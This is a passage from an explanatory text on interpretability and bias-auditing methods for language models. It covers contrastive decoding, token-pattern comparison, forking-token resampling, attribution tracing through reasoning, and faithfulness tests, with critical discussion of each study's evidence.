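But with only 100 patients and a significance threshold of about 0.4 per cent for each test, the tests could have detected huge effects and still missed a modest gender effect. The five significant results are uncertain too. Colourful edits often rewrote most of a description, and the paraphrasing model couldn't always change as much without altering the meaning. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22 per cent of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target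 size, and the rest were too small. This made it somewhat easier for the colourful edits to show a significant effect. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because half of the paraphrases for colourful edits reached at least 97 per cent of their target size.

### Why divergence detects more than the flip rate

A flip rate only registers a change when the most likely answer changes. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer stays the same, so the flip rate is unaffected. The midpoint is 0.90, and the JSD is

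½ [0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10)] + ½ [0.85 log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.10)] ≈ 0.021

Another edit might lower the probability from 0.51 to 0.49. Its JSD is only 0.0003, about 70 times smaller, but the flip rate counts it as a complete flip and ignores the larger change.

This matters most when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources, so hardly any edit could flip its answers. Yang and colleagues simulated effects of known size by adding random shifts to the model's real log-odds. In a typical setting, the JSD detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them only slightly more often than the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The simulation put the flip rate at a further disadvantage, because the researchers calculated it from randomly drawn answers but calculated the JSD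 from the exact probabilities. Anyone who has access to the probabilities but chooses to look only at answers has the same disadvantage.

The JSD in this form requires the probability of each possible answer, so people who see only the text cannot compute it. It is also of little use when the answer is a long essay, because the first token gives almost no information about the essay.

### An effect can be small but consistent

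The flip rate and the JSD measure the size of a change but not its direction, so they are poor at detecting bias, which is a consistent shift in one direction. Suppose a model is evenly split between hiring and rejecting each of ten applicants. Changing the name lowers the log-odds of hiring by 0.5 for all ten. A paraphrase raises them by 0.5 for five applicants and lowers them by the same amount for the other five. Both edits have the same average JSD, but the paraphrase has an average effect of zero, while the name change puts every applicant at a disadvantage.

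Yang and colleagues measured direction in a test on short professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, swapped the gender in the text, and recorded the logit difference between the two answers. They then fitted

change in logit difference = β × d + error

where d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and the change is relative to a paraphrase of the same biography. On 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for the 8B model and −0.49 for the 32B model, so a swap to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40 per cent. The p-values were far below one in a billion.

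The gender swap flipped the answer less than 1 percentage point more often than the paraphrase did. The logit differences had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. Flip rates alone would have made the models look almost unbiased.

Ignoring the direction of a shift weakens another of the paper's results. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, by changing the gender, race or age of a white 60-year-old man. On Llama 3.1 70B, making the person Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yet none of the 14 changes they tested had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase. All five measures used in these tests ignore the direction of the shift, whereas the average of 1.00 takes it into account. If the paraphrases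 raised the log-odds about as often as they lowered them, race could still have had a consistent effect.

An average of signed changes also needs a baseline edit, because the effects of paraphrasing don't always cancel out. Yang and colleagues also repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant after correction, but so were 18 of the 28 comparisons between a description and its paraphrase. These tests account for the direction of changes, so the paraphrases shifted the average probability that the model refused treatment, possibly because a single model wrote them all and gave them a common style.

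### Is a paraphrase a fair yardstick?

Paraphrases provide a fair baseline for a targeted edit only if they keep the meaning, and small changes in wording can affect a medical judgment. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a patient describes a "somewhat intense ache" after sneezing, and the paraphrase calls it a "fairly intense ache". A careful doctor could reasonably take the second description more seriously. Paraphrases that change the meaning change more answers than harmless edits would, which raises the baseline that a targeted edit has to exceed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against treating an insignificant result as evidence of no effect.

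Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't make two edits equivalent either. A gender swap changes short, common words throughout a text, while a paraphrase may change one adjective that bears on the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline edit, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Compared with this baseline, the edits that introduced uncertain or colourful language had large effects, probably because they changed far more of the text. The gender edits again had no significant effect. A conclusion is more convincing if it holds with two different baseline edits.

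The closest baseline for a targeted edit is an edit of the same form that should have no bearing on the answer. *ACE-Align* (2026), a study of how a described person's attributes affect a model's answers about cultural values, compared changing the person's education with changing a respondent's label from A to B or changing the initial of a name. The education edit had a larger effect, by more than 1.7 standard deviations. All three edits replace one short entry in a description, so the difference is unlikely to come from the form of the edit. Irrelevant entries are harder to find in free text, where nearly every word has some bearing on the answer.

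Another option, which Yang and colleagues mention but don't pursue, is to express the same change in several ways. An auditor could swap the pronouns in one version, change "male" to "female" in another and add "she is a woman" in a third. If the answer shifts in the same direction each time, the wording is unlikely to be the cause.

Whether to subtract the baseline depends on the question. A hospital checking whether a model treats women worse than men needs to subtract it, because random flips don't favour either group. But a patient whose diagnosis changed after a gender swap won't be much reassured that a paraphrase would have changed it too. For that patient, a 14 per cent flip rate for harmless rewording is a serious fault by itself.

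### Contrastive Input Decoding

A significant p-value shows that two prompts lead to different outputs, but not how the outputs differ. Reading the most likely answer to each prompt may not help, since the answers can be identical even when their probabilities differ. In *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023) reveal such differences by generating text that is likely after one prompt and unlikely after the other. Unlike contrastive scores, which compare two outputs for one prompt, this method compares the outputs of two prompts.

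At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token w after the original prompt x and after the contrast prompt x′. The method then changes the probabilities to

new p(w) ∝ p(w after x) × exp(λ × [p(w after x) − p(w after x′)])

This adds λ times the difference in probability to each token's logit. At λ = 0 the text is the model's ordinary output, and a higher λ exaggerates the difference between the prompts. The software appends each chosen token to both prompts, so the prompts still differ only by the original edit.

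Suppose a sentence about a failed job interview ends with "because he was too" or "because he was", and the model has three options for the next word (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | After x | After x′ | Difference | New probability at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| unqualified | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 | 0.44 |

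Greedy decoding would choose "nervous" after both prompts. The new probabilities put "unqualified" first, which shows that the model is four times as likely to produce it after x as after x′.

In one of Yona and colleagues' examples, an aspiring doctor fails an interview, and the two prompts differ only in whether they use "her" or "his". Flan-T5, a Google model with 780 million parameters, normally generated the same explanation for both, that the candidate was too nervous. At λ = 50, it generated the explanation that the woman "wore the wrong outfit to her interview" and that the man lacked the required skills and experience.

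Flan-T5 was also given sentences in which a software developer with a common American or Egyptian male name fails an interview. Raters judged an explanation biased if it depended on a trait such as the candidate's origin, religion or appearance. For Egyptian names, 10 per cent of the model's ordinary explanations were biased, compared with 45 per cent at λ = 10 and 36 per cent at λ = 50. For American names, none were biased at any of these settings.

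The method deliberately exaggerates differences, so these percentages don't measure how often the model would write such things in normal use. At λ = 50, a difference of 0.05 in probability makes a word about 12 times more likely relative to a word whose probability didn't change, so even two harmless versions of a prompt may lead to very different text. Contrasting two American names would show how much of the difference comes from changing a name at all.

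The formula can also miss changes in rare words. If a slur has a probability of 0.001 after one prompt and 0.00001 after the other, it is 100 times as likely after the first. But the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001, so even λ = 50 increases the slur's weight by only 5 per cent.

Yona and colleagues also use λ to measure the strength of an edit. They raise it until the similarity between the two continuations falls below a chosen threshold. The lower the λ needed, the stronger the edit's effect. Comparing this value across synonyms, irrelevant additions and changes in meaning gives a rough baseline for judging an edit. Flan-T5 was quite sensitive to edits that changed only the form of a sentence.

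### Spotlight

Contrastive Input Decoding needs the model's probabilities and produces text that the model wouldn't normally write. Spotlight, by Hedderich and colleagues, works with ordinary outputs. It collects several hundred answers to each prompt and searches for token patterns, sets of tokens that occur together in many more answers to one prompt than to the other. For instance, the pattern {Dear, Professor} might separate formal emails from informal ones. A person then reads the answers that contain each pattern to interpret it.

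Among thousands of possible patterns, many will differ between the two sets of texts by chance. Hedderich and colleagues chose an algorithm called Premise, which looks for the patterns that give the shortest description of both sets. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern saves more space than its own description takes up, so it leaves out most chance differences.

To test how reliable this is, they generated texts from a single prompt, split them into two groups and planted known differences. In one test they changed the pronouns so that half of the doctors in one group of stories were male, compared with 60 to 90 per cent in the other. Premise found the difference at every level except 60 per cent. That difference is hard to detect because, with about 213 stories per group, a gap of 10 percentage points is barely significant even if you know which word to test. When 80 per cent of the doctors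 in the second group were male, Premise found the difference with 50 stories per group but not with 10. GPT-4o found it with 10, but 50 full stories per group exceeded its usage limit.

A harder test replaced whole phrases in emails, such as formal greetings. Premise scored 0.37 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, and the other methods that could handle the data scored 0. Most of Premise's errors were near misses, such as finding "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" but not the "I" and "you" in the same phrase. A third test changed positive adjectives in film reviews to negative ones, and Premise found the common adjectives but missed many of the rarer ones.

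On real prompts, Spotlight found differences nobody had asked about. Llama 2 wrote 500 stories about a day in the life of a doctor, and 73 per cent of the doctors whose gender was clear were women. When the prompt called the doctor "Dr. Smith", 499 of the 500 were men, compared with 280 for "Dr. Li". The same technique can compare two models on one prompt. When Hedderich and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the share of Dr. Li stories that mentioned oatmeal for breakfast rose from 0 to 61 per cent.

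A pattern shows that a difference is consistent, but not which part of the edit caused it. Adding "Smith" might make the doctor male in the output because of that particular name, or because any surname would. Using "Dr. Li" as a baseline edit suggests that adding a surname accounts for part of the shift and "Smith" for the rest. Spotlight finds only differences in vocabulary, so it could miss a change in the order of an argument.

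Hedderich and colleagues then tested whether people need this help. They showed 47 participants two groups of ten short texts and asked for general differences between them. When shown no pattern, fewer than 60 per cent noticed that the doctors in one group differed in gender from those in the other. Only 25 per cent noticed that farmers in one group grew corn and those in the other grew maize and beans. Showing the relevant pattern significantly raised both figures.

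The farming texts had no other systematic difference, because the researchers had taken them all from one prompt and replaced the crops. But 54 per cent of the participants who saw no pattern reported further differences, such as hard work, machinery or the size of the farm, and so did 43 per cent of those who saw one. Some of them may have described the 20 texts correctly, since any ten texts will differ from another ten in some respect. If so, their mistake was to assume that the next ten would differ in the same way.

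## Finding and explaining the decisive word in a long answer

An influence score usually explains the choice of one output token, but a long answer contains hundreds or thousands of such choices. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 solutions that a reasoning model wrote to mathematics problems, averaging 4,208 tokens each. Scoring every token would produce thousands of heatmaps, most of them explaining choices of grammar or phrasing. To explain why a long answer is wrong, we first need to find the token that determined the outcome, and preferably a foil that would have led to a better answer.

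### Comparing the answer with and without context

One approach is to remove part of the input and look for the output tokens whose probabilities change most. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called PECoRe that does this and then explains the tokens it finds. In one example, a model translates a question about whether "they" are at the hotel into French, which has a masculine "they" (ils) and a feminine one (elles). Given the preceding sentences, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" Without them, it writes "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" PECoRe has five steps:

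1. Have the model write its answer with the context present.
2. Run the model over that same answer without the context, and record the next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each position. Mark the tokens where it is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer.
4. At each marked token, find out what the model would have written next without the context. After "Sont-" this is "ils", which becomes the foil for "elles".
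5. Use a contrastive influence score to find the context words behind the choice.

Step 2 keeps the text fixed because the two translations have different word orders, so comparing them position by position would be meaningless. Step 4 also provides a principled way to choose the foil, by taking the word that the model itself would have used.

For the last step, Sarti and colleagues tried the gradient norms of two quantities. One is the chosen token's probability with the context minus its probability without it. But the probability without the context doesn't depend on the context words, so its gradient there is zero, and the score is just the ordinary gradient norm of the token's probability. The other quantity is the KL divergence, whose gradient does use both runs:

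gradient of KL = Σ_w log[p(w with context) / p(w without)] × gradient of p(w with context)

This gives more weight to words whose probability the context changed by a large factor. Both scores were more reliable than attention weights, though the results varied a lot between examples.

PECoRe found errors that few people would think to test for. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and the method traced the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the preceding sentence. Another translation used the feminine "elles" for a king and his companion, apparently because the preceding sentence mentioned "a mob of market women".

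The threshold in step 3 is relative, so PECoRe will usually mark some tokens even in an answer that hardly depends on the context. Sarti and colleagues judged the method by whether it found the words people marked as relevant, but a model may rely on other words. They tested it only on translation, where most of the answer follows closely from the source text.

In longer answers, a token can depend strongly on the context without affecting the conclusion. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compared Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to school mathematics questions before and after suppressing one word of the prompt. In 45 per cent of cases, the first word that differed was a number, a name or a logical term. Yet the reasoning changed in substance in only 29 per cent of cases, and the final answer changed in 23 per cent.

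### Resampling to find where outcomes diverge

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, directly measured how the choice of each token affects the conclusion. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then listed the tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent at each position. They put each of these tokens in place of the original, had the model finish the answer 30 times, and recorded the conclusions. A forking token is one whose choice greatly changes the distribution of conclusions.

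Write o(w) for the distribution of conclusions after token w, and p(w) for that token's probability. The distribution just before the choice is then the weighted average

o = Σ_w p(w) × o(w)

In one question from the study, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely conclusion until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

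Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that "Mia" has a probability of 0.40 and never leads to the correct answer, "Robin" has 0.35 and always does, and the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.25 and lead to it 60 per cent of the time. Before a token is chosen, the chance of a correct answer is 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.50. Greedy decoding picks "Mia", the most likely token, and the chance falls to zero, even though the correct answer was the most likely conclusion.

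Resampling therefore provides the target, "Mia", and the foil, "Robin", that a contrastive score needs. The logit difference between them is worth explaining because the conclusion depends on it.

Some forks are less informative. On a physics question, the distribution stayed spread out until the model wrote its answer, "9.8", although its equation gave 8.9. The digit 9 had a probability of 54 per cent and 8 had 29 per cent. Other forks occurred at tokens that look irrelevant, such as an opening parenthesis before a remark that the solution didn't need.

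Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to find sudden changes in the distribution along each answer. They found at least one change in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43 per cent of answers to exam questions on many subjects, and 27 to 32 per cent of answers on three other question sets. The rate was 7 per cent for short stories and zero for a simple coin-flip task. These figures are rough because each task had only about 30 questions.

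The test follows only the path the model took. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of getting through a whole answer without drawing a token that would shift the distribution drastically (by at least 42 percentage points when there are two possible conclusions). The average chance was between 13 and 33 per cent for every task, and 20 per cent for coin flips. A model can therefore follow a stable path and still pass over many tokens that would have led to a different conclusion.

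Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each answer, and they tested only GPT-3.5, whose answers are far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

### Decisive steps in reasoning models

Bogdan and colleagues reduced the number of positions by resampling whole sentences. Their model, a version of Qwen-14B that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, wrote 144 sentences per solution on average. For each sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it, and compared the final answers with those from continuations that kept S. The importance of S is

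KL divergence from (answers when a different sentence T replaces S) to (answers when S stays)

They counted only replacements whose meaning differed enough from that of S, because a paraphrase of S says little about whether S mattered.

An older method, which takes much less compute, interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations change the forced answer most, while plans and changes of mind have the largest effect under resampling. Suppose the model writes "Let me convert this to decimal instead". An answer forced at that point may be no better than before, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. But if the sentence leads to a calculation that the model would otherwise have skipped, the sentence's score under resampling includes the effect of that calculation.

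The evidence is narrow because Bogdan and colleagues used only ten problems. They chose problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, so its solutions were more likely than most to contain turning points. They also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The correlation between these results and those from resampling was only 0.20, though they consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different effects.

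Resampling once can also miss important ideas, because reasoning models often return to them. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that the content of a removed sentence may reappear later in the solution. The sentence then looks unimportant, just as a clue that appears twice does when we delete only one copy. The paper therefore measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the entire solution.

A single token can still do lasting damage to an answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studied tokens that trigger failures in mathematical reasoning. Removing the first such token let the model recover. When the token was kept and the model continued each solution 64 times, at least one attempt succeeded for 67 to 100 per cent of solutions across the settings tested. Requiring only one success in 64 attempts is a lenient test. Even if a token reduced the chance of success to 5 per cent per attempt, the model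 would still succeed at least once 96 per cent of the time.

Because resampling takes so much computation, a quick way to guess where the turning points are would help. One candidate is entropy, which measures how evenly the next-token probabilities spread over the vocabulary, though it can be high when only the phrasing is uncertain and low when the model writes a wrong number. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches where the model's confidence indicates a fork, and found that the tokens there were mostly small mathematical symbols such as "=", "(" and "x". On one set of competition problems, 83 per cent of the branching points fell within or just after a key reasoning step. This is encouraging, although a token inside a key step doesn't necessarily change the result.

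*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared such shortcuts with actual outcomes. The researchers cut solutions at up to 128 line breaks and had the model finish each one 16 times from every cut to estimate how its chance of success changed along the solution. In one solution by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, each method chose ten places to branch. Six of the ten chosen by entropy were in a stretch where every continuation already succeeded. The changes in success rate at entropy's ten places added up to 0.44, compared with 1.56 for a method that prompts the model for its answer at each line break and chooses places where the first-token probabilities change suddenly.

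Across four models and two benchmarks, one of the paper's methods always performed best, and entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks blindly. The margins were sometimes small. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average error in reconstructing the success curve was 5.94 to 5.99 for the paper's methods and 6.04 when GPT-5.5 read the solution and rated each step. Asking for the answer early can also miss a plan whose effect comes later, a weakness that Bogdan and colleagues identified. This method is best used to select a few places for resampling.

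### Carrying influence back through earlier output

Most of the influence on the decisive token may come from the model's own earlier output, as in the French translation of "The dog is black". Researchers often set the scores of earlier output tokens to zero and report only the scores of the prompt tokens.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead pass those scores back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, starts by applying any ordinary influence score to every output token. For each token, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the resulting weights add up to one.

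Suppose a user tells a model that Anna has three boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2, then asks whether the number left is even or odd. The model writes "12", then "10", then "even". If "12", "2" and "three" have raw scores of 3, 2 and −1 for their influence on "10", their weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The table shows invented weights for the whole chain.

| Output token | Direct weights | Weights traced back to the prompt |
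|---|---|---|
| 12 | "three" 0.5, "4" 0.5 | "three" 0.5, "4" 0.5 |
| 10 | "12" 0.6, "2" 0.4 | "three" 0.3, "4" 0.3, "2" 0.4 |
| even | "10" 0.8, "even or odd" 0.2 | "three" 0.24, "4" 0.24, "2" 0.32, "even or odd" 0.2 |

We trace "10" back by replacing its weight of 0.6 on "12" with 0.6 times the weights of "12", which gives "three" and "4" 0.3 each. We then replace the weight of "even" on "10" the same way. A method that ignored the earlier output would attribute "even" entirely to the question and give the three numbers no weight.

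For a long answer, CAGE does all of this at once. If A is the table of direct weights, then

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct effects, A² the effects that pass through one intermediate token, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The sum ends because each token can depend only on earlier ones. For any single output token, the weights on the prompt add up to one.

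Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. Adding CAGE improved the result in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was 16 per cent on school mathematics problems and 11 per cent on the other two datasets, one of which required combining facts from several passages. Some gains were negligible, such as an improvement from 0.185 to 0.184.

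The average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent mentioned in the abstract come from a different measure, the share of relevant sentences in a mathematics problem that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. Methods that spread the score evenly, as CAGE tends to, do better on this measure, but a model may not rely on every relevant sentence equally.

The deletion test also doesn't show whether CAGE predicts what would happen if the model reasoned again. Deleting "three" from the prompt while leaving "12" in the answer might not affect "even", because the model can still read "12". CAGE assigns "three" a share of the influence because a different number of boxes would probably have led to a different product. Checking this would require editing the prompt and letting the model write a new answer, but the deletion test measures only the probability of the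 old one.

Multiplying the weights assumes that influence passes through each step in proportion, which needn't be true. If Anna had five boxes instead of three, the model would write "20" and "18", and the answer would still be "even". The calculation requires the number of boxes, but here that number doesn't affect the answer.

Setting negative scores to zero is a more serious problem for contrastive explanations. In the earlier example about a travel plan without commas, the word "commas" had a negative score in Qwen3-4B because it counted against writing a comma, and CAGE would discard that score. However, Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made totals grow extremely large or cancel out over several steps, and the explanations usually did worse in the deletion test. FlashTrace, a method that *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) describes briefly, also traces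 influence from a stretch of output through intermediate reasoning to the source text.

### Choosing a target and foil for a real error

Tan and colleagues combined several of these ideas to find out why models fail on ordinary benchmarks. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks in which the model operates software. The long tasks averaged 12,374 input tokens.

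The target is the first wrong token, where the answer departs from a correct course. Four large language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, two or more models chose exactly the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87 to 89 per cent. Exact agreement matters more for a contrastive score, because moving the target by even one position changes both the word to explain and its possible foils.

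The foil has to lead to a correct answer when it replaces the target. Tan and colleagues chose the highest-ranked token that worked from the model's ten most likely tokens at that position. If none worked, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand. They also required the target's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, so the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

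These rules excluded most of the failures:

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Usable pairs | No clear first error | No working foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% | 0% | 67.3% |
| Software tasks (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% | 5% | 68% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% | 43.3% | 36.8% |

Most of the remaining failures were excluded because the answer never ended or because of the minimum logit difference. A missing foil often means that no single token could have corrected the answer, for instance because the model lacked the ability to solve the task. The usable cases are therefore the failures that one token could correct, and they may have simpler causes than the others. Their number is also unclear, because a rate of 20.8 per cent implies about 55 usable failures on the instruction benchmark, but an appendix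 describes 21 as all the clean cases.

The choice of foil seems to matter only moderately when several would work. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten words that most strongly supported the error stayed the same.

### What the scores revealed

For each usable pair, Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to divide the logit difference among the input tokens. Two people judged whether each resulting heatmap explained the error. It did in most of the usable cases on instructions, software tasks and programming. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word, and the second most common was too much weight on an irrelevant one.

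In one programming task, the models had to return the even digits between two numbers, a and b, in ascending order. The examples included the pair 8 and 2, so the loop had to start from the smaller number. Qwen3-0.6B should have written "range(min" but wrote "range(a". Its heatmap showed that an earlier "(a" in the prompt strongly supported this choice. The same "(a" had much less influence in Qwen3-8B. The smaller model may simply have repeated a familiar string.

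The travel plan without commas shows how much interpretation a heatmap requires. In Qwen3-0.6B, the word "commas" did not count against writing a comma, which Tan and colleagues classify as too little weight on a relevant word. But in a comparison of scoring methods on the same example, they report that AttnLRP gave high importance to "commas" and "not allowed", while plain gradients highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

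Both descriptions can be true if the score of "commas" was large and positive, meaning that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. That would be a different fault from ignoring the instruction. Repeating "no commas" more emphatically might help if the model gives the word too little weight, but it could lead to more commas if the word itself encourages them.

Mathematics was the exception because many of its errors remained unexplained, even though it had the highest share of usable pairs. In one case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41. It correctly wrote 1.4, but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. A heatmap can show that the model used the numbers in the calculation, but not how it computed the wrong digit from them.

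### Following relevance across layers

When the heatmap didn't explain an error, Tan and colleagues built a graph of how relevance moves through the network. Each node is the vector for one token at one layer. Its relevance is gradient times input, h · g, where h is the vector and g is its gradient under AttnLRP's rules. One backward pass gives this value for every node, but it doesn't show which lower nodes a given node's relevance came from.

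To weight the edges leading to an upper node, the software holds the node's gradient g constant and makes h · g the new quantity to explain, where h is the node's vector. It then backpropagates from h · g to the lower layer and multiplies each vector there by its new gradient, which gives the weight of the edge from that vector's node to the upper node.

This takes one backward pass for every upper node, so a long prompt would need thousands of passes for each pair of layers. Tan and colleagues save time by processing several copies of the prompt together, with a different upper node in each. For 252 tokens on Qwen3-0.6B, processing 16 copies at once reduced the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. They then keep just enough of the strongest edges to carry 85 per cent of the relevance between each pair of layers.

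In one example, the prompt asked the model to repeat the request and then give two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", the word that followed the copied passage in the prompt, instead of opening the first name with "<<". The heatmap showed strong influence in favor of each token, but the logit difference was 5.25, which makes "First" about 190 times as likely as "<<".

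The graph shows that support for the brackets rose sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded the support for "First". The word "First" in the prompt then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while two at layers 22 and 24 supported the brackets. An engineer can see from this which layers to examine, but not why the model kept copying, because each node combines everything that the vector represents. Graphs built from learned features are meant to separate those parts.

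Tan and colleagues also looked for common types of failure in the graphs of 23 cases that the heatmaps hadn't explained. They grouped the graphs by how relevance grew from layer to layer and also by where the relevance came from, but the two methods gave completely different groups. The main pattern was that the largest shifts tended to occur late, with medians between layers 20 and 26 of the model's 28.

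### How strong is the evidence?

To check the scores, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, and 3.7 with plain gradients. Both LRP methods succeeded in every case, and gradients succeeded in 96.7 per cent.

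The paper calls this the "fix rate", but a model that stops choosing one wrong token may choose another. In the travel plan, masking a word could replace the comma with a semicolon, or with a word that leads to a comma later. Letting the model finish the answer and marking it again would have shown whether the edit fixed anything. The comparison also has no random baseline. The earlier experiments with headlines suggest that masking almost any word can change what a small model writes, so we can't tell how much better 1.7 is than chance.

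The judgments about the causes of failure are less reliable. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed on the type of failure in 39 per cent of the instruction cases, 40 per cent of the mathematics cases and 58 per cent of the programming cases. In the final labels for the instruction cases, the three types made up 70, 25 and 5 per cent. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 56 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues report agreement after the discussion only for programming, where it reached 83 per cent. The definitions can evidently be taught, but someone who reads a heatmap without that training may well reach a different conclusion.

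Tan and colleagues also gave larger Qwen3 models the examples where the 0.6B model had failed to follow instructions. The scores became more negative, meaning that more of the input favored the foil, and the researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which is negative when a model prefers the foil, so a larger model that prefers the foil must have more negative scores overall. Only the distribution of the scores across the input could show that the reasons are better, such as the shift towards the foil in the words that state the instruction.

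A similar problem affects their comparison of training stages. They selected failures from step 1,000 of Olmo-3-7B-Think's training and found one of the largest changes in the scores by step 2,000. Cases chosen because a model failed at one step will tend to look better at the next, even if the model hasn't improved overall. Including failures from step 2,000 and checking them at step 1,000 would show how much of the change this selection explains.

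All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tan and colleagues turned off the written reasoning on every benchmark except the software tasks. They did this because a reasoning model may make an error and then correct it, in which case the first wrong token has no effect on the final answer and isn't the decisive one. For example, one of Bogdan and colleagues' problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three. If the model later corrects that count, the sentence that prompts the correction may be decisive.

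Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis of 21 instruction failures with written reasoning turned on. The labels stayed the same in 16 cases, and the target and foil were different in four. In the remaining case, the model never finished its answer.

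## Testing whether an influence score is right

A heatmap can look convincing and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. In the paper's example, a judge sees an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third property, utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone with a task, such as guessing which word GPT-2 preferred.

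An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with highlighted content words and distrust the others, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. People also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would have to know already how the model reached its output, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

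Every explanation is simpler than the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is too easy to prove a method unfaithful with a counterexample. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Deleting the top tokens, or keeping only those

The most common tests treat a high score as a prediction about what deletion would do. Let T be the k highest-scoring tokens and f the probability of the original answer. Then

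comprehensiveness = f(full prompt) − f(prompt without T)

sufficiency = f(full prompt) − f(T alone)

If the scores are right, comprehensiveness should be high, because the answer depends on the deleted tokens, and sufficiency should be close to zero, because T alone supports the answer.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both give poor results for a score that ranks the tokens correctly. When either of two clues is enough for the prediction, comprehensiveness at k = 1 is zero even if the score ranks both clues above every irrelevant word. When the prediction depends on both clues, sufficiency at k = 1 is poor for any ranking. Trying several values of k helps. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to an assumption behind heatmaps in general, that different parts of the input contribute independently.

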